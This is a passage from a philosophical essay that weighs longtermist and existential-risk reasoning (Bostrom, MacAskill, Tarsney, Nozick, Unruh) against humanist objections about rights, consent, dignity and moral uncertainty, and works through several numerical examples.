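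Loi and colleagues also criticise people who treat superintelligence as inevitable. If we assume it is coming, we ask how to make it safe and forget to ask whether we want it or who should build it. The systems they call hypothetical seem less remote now, because AI has advanced quickly since they wrote, but the public can still ask who should build them and on what terms. Loi and colleagues want citizens and affected communities to take part in such decisions, and governments to assess how AI systems affect fundamental rights. These assessments could use numbers as long as they also explained what the numbers leave out.

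The paper goes too far when it says that genuine dialogue with longtermists is impossible until they give up their methods. A planner can calculate which of two vaccine programmes would save more lives and still refuse to test either on prisoners by force. The paper itself suggests common ground when it describes how human rights violations could weaken democracy and make cooperation harder, leaving us unable to deal with an existential threat. A strategist should welcome that argument, but a Kantian would want to protect rights even if violating them made everyone safer.

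### Risks that nobody agreed to

Defenders of strong regulation can also appeal to consent, because the makers of an unregulated dangerous technology expose other people to risks those people have not accepted. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not, and the first test three years later proved them right. The public had no say in whether to take the risk. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with a force of about 6 megatons, but it reached 15. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

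Schweitzer made this complaint about the fallout from such tests. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* raises the same issue about experiments that carry a small chance of global disaster. It objects that the people in charge of experimental facilities choose which scientists to consult, and that these scientists judge the acceptable risk by their own standards, which the public may not share.

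Leaving the decision to each laboratory also tends to favour the least cautious one. Suppose 100 laboratories consider the same dangerous experiment, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent

Ninety-nine laboratories might refuse to do something and still suffer the consequences when another goes ahead. Bostrom and his colleagues call this problem the "unilateralist's curse". It is a strong objection to the view that a government respects consent simply by doing nothing.

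The reply justifies some restrictions much better than others. A laboratory that makes a virus more infectious endangers other people and can avoid the restriction by giving up the experiment, so it resembles the hijackers more than their passengers, even if its staff mean well. A schoolteacher who has to wear a freedom tag endangers nobody and can do nothing to avoid it. To justify tagging her, a government would have to show that watching laboratories and their suppliers could not prevent the catastrophe. It might be able to show this if somebody discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

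## Whether dignity and reverence can be written into the calculation

A strategist can answer almost any humanist objection by including it in the calculation. If dignity, freedom or reverence for life matters, then a world with less of it is worse, and the strategist can count that loss. If a schoolteacher objects to wearing a freedom tag, for example, the government's economists may already have put a value on privacy, multiplied it by the number of people who would lose it, and subtracted the total from the benefit of preventing a catastrophe. Whether this should satisfy her depends on how the strategist counts the loss.

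### Freedom as one more good

The simplest method is to add freedom and dignity to the list of things that make a future good. MacAskill and Assadi's *Beyond Existential Risk* shows how much difference this can make. It divides an action's value into existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of an existential catastrophe, and trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future will be if no catastrophe happens.

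Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript 0 stands for doing nothing and 1 for taking the action. If a future with a catastrophe is worth nothing, the action's value is:

(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

The first term is the existential impact and the second is the trajectory impact.

In their main example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1 per cent. A strong world government would remove the risk. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. If the future without this government is worth 100:

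Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1

Trajectory impact: 1 × (95 − 100) = −5

The world government therefore makes things worse by 4. Maxipok implies that we should set it up anyway, because a loss of 5 per cent is too small to be an existential catastrophe and so has no weight.

One awkward case doesn't refute a rule of thumb like maxipok, but MacAskill and Assadi argue that such cases could be common. Maxipok works well if nearly every possible future is either close to the best or close to worthless, since there is then little to gain by improving a future in which we survive. Bostrom suggested that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best one. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what was good and not care, or could deliberately avoid finding out. Different groups might also divide up the galaxy, some using their shares well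 and others badly, which would leave the total value somewhere in between.

Some of these differences would also persist. AI systems that can copy themselves exactly could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and whoever first settles a star system might be able to hold it for good. MacAskill and Assadi think that values or institutions are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to die out. They want altruists to consider any decision that could change the expected value of the future by 0.1 per cent or more.

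MacAskill's own estimates in Forethought's *Better Futures* further weaken the case for treating survival as the only thing that matters. He puts our chance of surviving the century above 80 per cent, but expects that if we survive, the future will be less than 10 per cent as good as the best we could feasibly achieve. At exactly 80 and 10 per cent, the future has an expected value of 8, where the best feasible future is worth 100. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 16.

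Humanists could support much of what follows from this. For example, MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties should expire unless later generations renew them, which would limit the power over descendants that Lewis feared.

### What the two impacts leave out

Even if freedom is counted as a good, a large enough extinction risk can outweigh it. In the world-government example, the authoritarian government would be the better option if the extinction risk were above 5 per cent.

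The price can also be very low if the loss of freedom is temporary. Suppose a different world government would remove the same 1 per cent risk but tyrannise everyone for a century, then collapse and leave no trace. If the future lasts a million years and each century is equally valuable, destroying all the value of one century costs:

100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01

Removing the risk is worth 1, a hundred times as much. MacAskill and Assadi could reply that tyrannies do have lasting effects. They point out that a dictator who is secure for ten years may use that time to secure another twenty, and then acquire technology that makes the regime permanent. This is a good reason for caution, but it concerns what happens afterwards. The people who lived under the tyranny would have been wronged even if it had no lasting effects.

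The measure also does not account for how a government comes to power. The future would be worth 95 whether voters chose the first world government in a fair referendum or an army imposed the same institutions by force, provided the institutions worked equally well from then on.

Reverence for things other than people is easier to include. A planner could follow Dworkin by subtracting value for destroying sacred things and adding nothing for creating them. If the planner applied this rule to human lives, the unborn would no longer count in the choice between saving a thousand patients and lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million. People now alive would still count, so lowering the risk would still win, but by eight to one instead of ten million to one. The planner would have to count only lives that exist at the time of the choice. Otherwise each birth would eventually add a death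 to the losses and nothing to the gains, and the best plan would be for everyone to stop having children.

A forester who burns a strip of ancient woodland to save five other woods from a fire is making this kind of calculation. Few people would call that irreverent, but people would object if she treated a person that way.

### Nozick's mob

A strategist could try to protect people by counting each violation of their rights as a very bad outcome. Philosophers call this consequentialising, which means turning a rule about how to act into a ranking of outcomes. Nozick called one version a "utilitarianism of rights" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*.

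He imagined a mob, enraged by a crime, that is about to rampage through part of a town. An official could calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. Suppose the mob would otherwise kill five people, and that executing the man is as serious a violation as each of those murders. If each violation has a value of −*v*:

Execute the innocent man: −*v*

Refuse: −5*v*

Under this calculation, the official should execute him, however large the penalty *v* is. A strategist who wants to show great respect for rights may set *v* at a million or a billion, but this makes the five murders worse by the same factor as the execution.

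Counting rights violations also brings the unborn back into the calculation. Suppose 10¹⁶ people will live in the future and one in a thousand will suffer a grave violation of their rights, for a total of 10¹³ violations. If a police state today could reduce that total by one part in a million, it would prevent ten million violations, so by this calculation it would be right to imprison a million innocent people to achieve that reduction.

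One remedy is to let agents give extra weight to what they do themselves. If the official counts his own violations ten times as heavily as other people's, he compares −10*v* with −5*v* and refuses, but he would go ahead if the mob were going to kill eleven. The weighting also doesn't help if he knows that he will tell five equally wrong lies next week unless he lies today. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, points out that a constraint on lying would still forbid today's lie, so the official would also need to give more weight to what he does now than to what he does later. Each person then ranks the same outcomes differently at different times, so there is no single total for a planner to maximise, and the strategist has accepted side constraints and is merely writing them as numbers.

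If violating rights is so terrible, it can seem irrational to refuse to commit one violation that would prevent several. Nozick answered that rights limit what we may do to people and do not set us a goal. Thomas Nagel and Frances Kamm later developed a related answer. If the official may execute one person to prevent five murders, then he may kill any of the six when doing so would prevent enough murders. If he may not, all six are inviolable, even though five of them will die. This fits Bader's view of dignity as a status, because people have a status even when others ignore it. Still, this answer explains what we would give up by permitting the execution better than it shows that the five should accept their deaths.

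### Dignity before everything else

If every finite penalty is too small, we could give dignity absolute priority, so that no amount of any other good could justify violating it. This works well when we know whether an act would violate someone's dignity, but it becomes difficult when we aren't sure.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, illustrates the difficulty using the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. If courts may take no risk of doing so, they can never convict anyone. If the ban applies only when we are certain that the defendant is innocent, it will almost never apply. The natural compromise is to let a court convict if the probability of innocence is below a threshold of, say, 5 per cent.

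Frank Jackson and Michael Smith found a problem with thresholds in "Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty" (2006). In their example, which Tarsney retells, two skiers are coming down a mountain by different routes. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people, and we can stop them only by shooting them. We may shoot a skier who is trying to kill people, but we must never shoot one who doesn't realise the danger. Suppose there is a 4 per cent chance that each is innocent, independently of the other. With a threshold of 5 per cent, we may shoot the first skier and we may shoot the second. But the chance of killing at least one innocent person if we shoot both is:

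1 − (0.96 × 0.96) = 7.84 per cent

So it seems that we may shoot either skier but not both.

The best solution is to consider each skier's possible objection separately. The first can object to a 4 per cent chance that we are killing him wrongly, and shooting the second doesn't make that objection any stronger. If the constraint exists to protect individuals, rather than to keep the shooter from doing wrong, we have no reason to add the two risks together.

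Tarsney describes a series of cases that makes this answer harder to defend. An agent may presumably take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If she does this a thousand times, she will almost certainly kill someone innocent. Next, suppose she can do all of this at once by pressing a single button. Then suppose she knows that exactly ten of the thousand people she will kill are innocent, but not which ten. Finally, suppose she learns their names. She is now killing ten people she knows to be innocent to save 10,000. The absolutist forbids this, yet each step between the cases seems too small to matter.

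An absolutist concerned with individual complaints can reject the last step. Until she learns which targets are innocent, each has a 1 per cent chance of being innocent, but afterwards ten identifiable people certainly are. Many people make a similar distinction in Frick's vaccine case, where they prefer a small risk to every child over certain death for children whom doctors can already identify. Letting so much depend on knowing who the victims are is uncomfortable, but the view isn't obviously confused. It also distinguishes ordinary courts from a state that imprisons a hundred innocent people for every plotter, because each of those prisoners is about 99 per cent likely to be innocent, which is above any reasonable threshold.

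Tarsney tries to derive the threshold from the principle that we should not choose an option if another is at least as likely to reach every level of merit and more likely to reach some. In his example, he is unsure whether he promised to help a friend paint her house during a big game. Keeping a promise ranks above any pleasure and breaking one ranks below any disappointment, so he must paint if it is at least 50 per cent likely that he promised. He admits that 50 per cent would be far too lax for a judge who might punish an innocent person, and leaves room for stricter principles.

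Lee-Stronach (2020), in *Moral priorities under risk*, defends absolute priorities by allowing us to ignore small enough risks. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects that what we may ignore then depends on how we describe the situation. Suppose a chemical test gives each of 100 villagers an independent one-in-10,000 chance of dying, and we ignore risks below one in a thousand. We could then ignore the risk to each villager taken separately, but not the roughly 1 per cent chance that somebody in the village dies.

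Giving dignity infinite weight in an expected-value calculation causes a worse problem, because nearly every action then looks equally bad. Almost any action has some chance of violating somebody's dignity, and even a tiny chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss. If protecting those who have dignity also has infinite value, then any chance of preventing extinction justifies any finite sacrifice, which again puts survival first. Absolute priority for dignity is therefore plausible only as a limit on what we do, and even then we need some way to handle the risk of violating it.

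### A ceiling on value

Another way to make the calculation more acceptable to humanists is to have each extra life add less value than the one before. The enormous populations in Bostrom's estimates then lose most of their influence on the result. For example, the value of all history could be *N* ÷ (*N* + 10¹¹), where *N* is the number of people who ever live, which stays below 1 however large *N* becomes.

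| People who ever live | Value of history |
|---|---|
| 10¹¹ (roughly everyone born so far) | 0.5 |
| 10¹² | 0.91 |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.99999 |
| 10⁵² | Just under 1 |

If there is a ceiling on how good a future can be, minds on computers could add less than 0.00001 to the value of a long history on Earth. That seems close to common sense. MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia of a hundred billion free and happy people, and doubt that any future could be so good that we should give up this utopia for a 0.1 per cent chance of it. A ceiling also limits how much we should sacrifice for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

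But the ceiling has odd effects on the choice between the thousand patients and the small reduction in extinction risk. Reducing the risk by one in a million is worth about 5 × 10⁻⁷ on this scale. If we count each rescue as adding one life, saving the patients is worth 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ if humanity is about to die out, but only 10⁻¹⁸ if another 10¹⁶ people will follow. With a 10 per cent chance of early extinction, reducing the risk is still worth about 2,000 times as much as saving the patients. And the patients' lives matter billions of times less if humanity has a long future, which no doctor should accept. MacAskill and Assadi object more generally that a ceiling makes today's choices depend on how well things went in ancient societies, or are going on other planets.

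They also doubt that there is a limit to how bad things can get. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, however large it already is. If badness can grow without limit and goodness can't, even a tiny chance that suffering will fill the roughly 10²² star systems we could reach outweighs every good future. We might then have reason to hope for extinction. A humanist who proposed the limit on goodness to protect living people would be unlikely to welcome that conclusion.

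### Averages in a very large world

We could also judge a world by the average welfare of its inhabitants instead of the total. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) gives an example in which ten billion people each have a welfare of 1, and we can either double everyone's welfare or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. If we judge by the average, doubling is better however many people we could create, because it raises the average to 2, while adding the new people can never raise it above 1.5.

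That reasoning assumes that nobody else exists. Suppose there are also 10¹⁵ other beings, such as animals that lived in the past, whose average welfare is 0.5 and whom our choice doesn't affect. The table shows the average welfare for each option if there are a trillion new people.

| Option | Average without the others | Average with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1 | 0.500005 |
| Raise ten billion people from 1 to 2 | 2 | 0.500015 |
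| Create a trillion people at 1.5 | 1.495 | 0.501004 |

Creating the new people now raises the average about a hundred times as much as helping the existing ones. Because the background population is so large, neither option changes the average much. Each new person raises it by almost the same small amount, in proportion to how far their welfare exceeds 0.5, so we are in effect adding up individual contributions again.

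Tarsney and Thomas prove that many theories behave this way. As the unaffected population grows, averaging comes to agree with a theory that adds up how far each life exceeds the background average. Several egalitarian theories come to agree with one that adds up welfare but gives more weight to the worse off. Even with the ceiling, if 10²⁰ other people live elsewhere in the universe, the formula used above again puts reducing extinction risk ahead of the thousand patients by about ten million to one.

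The result depends on the background being large enough. Tarsney and Thomas argue that it is at least much larger than the present human population, since the Earth alone has trillions of vertebrates. But how large it must be depends on how many lives are at stake, and a background of that size might be small beside 10⁵² minds on computers. Someone could also object to averaging people's welfare with that of fish, though Tarsney and Thomas answer that objection. And if the background beings were very happy, adding moderately happy people would make the world worse.

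More importantly for humanists, the proof covers theories that rank worlds by how many beings there are at each level of welfare, which neither Scanlon's contractualism nor Kant's account of dignity does. Critics who only replace Bostrom's formula with another may therefore end up with a position close to his, but the proof doesn't affect those who deny that any such formula tells us what to do.

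### When the stakes are high enough

Strategists can try to win over even those critics by arguing that any sensible morality pays more attention to consequences as the stakes rise. Greaves and MacAskill rely on this idea to get from value to duty. Mogensen criticises an earlier and stronger version of their principle. The present, milder one doesn't apply where there are serious side constraints or major personal prerogatives. (A prerogative is a permission to favour one's own life and projects over the best outcome.)

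Greaves and MacAskill support the idea with examples in which most people accept that high stakes can outweigh a moral rule or a personal freedom. Kant said that we must not lie even to save a friend's life, and hardly anyone agrees with him. In wartime a state may ask people to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives. Governments also pay more attention to consequences than individuals do, and Greaves and MacAskill suggest that this is partly because more depends on what governments decide. They also consider whether longtermism demands too much, and think that even if there is a limit to what morality can require of us, rich societies are nowhere near it.

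They also ask whether their argument would have justified the guillotine if the French Revolution had good long-run effects. They think it would not, because constraints on killing may be absolute or nearly so, and because there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term benefit. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

Both reasons matter, because many people hold that constraints are strong but not absolute. Suppose someone believes that we may kill an innocent person only to save at least a million others. By Greaves and MacAskill's own illustration, a gift of $10,000 might lower the risk of extinction by one in ten billion. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the expected benefit is:

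10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 1 million lives

Suppose a defender of constraints allows killing when the number of lives at stake passes some limit. If expected future lives count towards that limit, she would have to permit killing a stranger for his savings, so long as the killer gave $10,000 of them to the right cause. Greaves and MacAskill could rightly reply that there are usually honest ways to raise $10,000, but that isn't the main reason to spare the stranger. A defender of constraints should say that only lives we can save with reasonable confidence may override a constraint.

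Mogensen objects more generally that adding up benefits may be the right way to judge how good an outcome is, but not how strong our reasons to act are. If so, the stakes could be astronomically high while our reason to act on them remained fairly weak. Heikkinen likewise traces the conflict between strong longtermism and partial aggregation to the claim about high stakes.

### Unruh on the freedom to choose whom to help

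In "Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best", a chapter in the collection edited by Greaves and colleagues, Charlotte Unruh rejects even the milder form of the principle, in which prerogatives reduce a general duty to do as much good as possible. She thinks the duty to help others is limited from the start. We must help often enough, but we may choose whom to help and how, and our commitments and relationships can affect that choice. Someone who gives to a local hospice therefore doesn't need an excuse for not giving to asteroid research.

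Richard Chappell, a philosopher with utilitarian sympathies, replies in *In Defense of Stakes Sensitivity*. He imagines a person drowning while our finger rests on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. It would be indecent not to press it, even if rescuing swimmers had nothing to do with our commitments. He then adds a second button that would support the arts, and only the button we press first will work. Some people might think we may choose the arts over one swimmer, but nobody should think so if the lifeguard button would instead prevent a genocide.

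Chappell also argues that little depends on whether we have a duty to choose the best cause, because a good person deciding where to give wants to do more than the minimum. Unruh had anticipated this argument, and finds it unclear what difference the size of the future makes if helping the present and helping the future both go beyond duty. Chappell finds this puzzling, because the size of the future could still show which choice was better.

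The buttons show that our freedom to choose has limits. But they are certain to prevent a drowning or a genocide, while the $10,000 gift will almost certainly prevent nothing. Chappell can extend the lesson of the genocide case to the gift only if the expected lives of people who may never be born give us reasons as strong as a genocide does, which Mogensen and the contractualists deny.

Unruh's view is also easier to apply to donors than to governments. A finance minister isn't free to spend public money on her own commitments. But she owes patients in public hospitals more than charity, because they have paid taxes towards their care and relied on receiving it. A duty of that kind may take priority over doing good elsewhere.

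Another of Unruh's points could support part of the survival-first strategy. According to *Longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, she notes that causing harm seems worse than failing to provide a benefit. A laboratory that risks releasing an engineered virus may harm people, while a state that neglects to search for asteroids only fails to protect them. Since Bostrom expects most existential risk to come from human inventions, a stricter duty not to cause harm would cover many of the dangers he fears most, even if we had no duty to make the future as good as possible.

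### Acting without knowing which theory is right

Few people can be certain that Kant, Scanlon or Bostrom is right, so it can be sensible to give each view some weight. Frank Jackson's example, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, shows why. A doctor has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it but not cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill him, and she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe A, although she knows it isn't the best drug.

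Someone unsure which moral theory is right might choose a policy that is acceptable under every theory, though best under none. A programme to find large asteroids is a good candidate if it violates nobody's rights and takes little money from hospitals.

The usual way to make this precise is to multiply how much is at stake on each theory by our confidence in the theory. Suppose we are 99 per cent confident in contractualism and 1 per cent confident in total utilitarianism. Contractualism favours saving the thousand patients, and we can put the importance of doing so at 1,000. Utilitarianism favours reducing the risk of extinction, with an expected benefit of ten billion lives:

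Patients: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990

Extinction risk: 0.01 × 10,000,000,000 = 100 million

In the calculation, utilitarianism outweighs the competing view by about 100,000 to one, even though we think utilitarianism is almost certainly false. The result would reverse only if our confidence in utilitarianism fell below one in ten million. But if we also have slight confidence in a view on which violating rights is infinitely bad, that view outweighs utilitarianism whenever the two conflict.

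These calculations assume that a unit of importance means the same in each theory. Among the alternatives that MacAskill and Assadi list is to rescale the theories so that the distance between the best and worst possible outcomes is the same in each. If the utilitarian scale runs from extinction to 10¹⁶ lives, ten billion lives are a millionth of it. Suppose that, for the contractualist, abandoning the patients is a thousandth as bad as the worst thing a government could do. Then:

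Patients: 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099

Extinction risk: 0.01 × 0.000001 = 0.00000001

The calculation now favors the patients by about 100,000 to one. We changed only the exchange rate between the theories, and MacAskill and Assadi report no consensus on which rate is right, or even on whether such comparisons make sense. They also warn against methods that let theories with higher stakes dominate. For any theory with very high stakes, we can describe another with stakes a hundred times as high, and we may have no good reason to think it a hundred times less likely. If we keep reasoning this way, the expected value grows without limit, so we can't use it to decide.

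A government could avoid exchange rates by dividing its budget. If its citizens gave utilitarianism 1 per cent of their confidence, it could spend 1 per cent of the money on what utilitarians recommend. This is a practical way for humanists and strategists to share a budget, but it doesn't help when the state must decide whether to shoot down an airliner or detain someone who has done nothing wrong.
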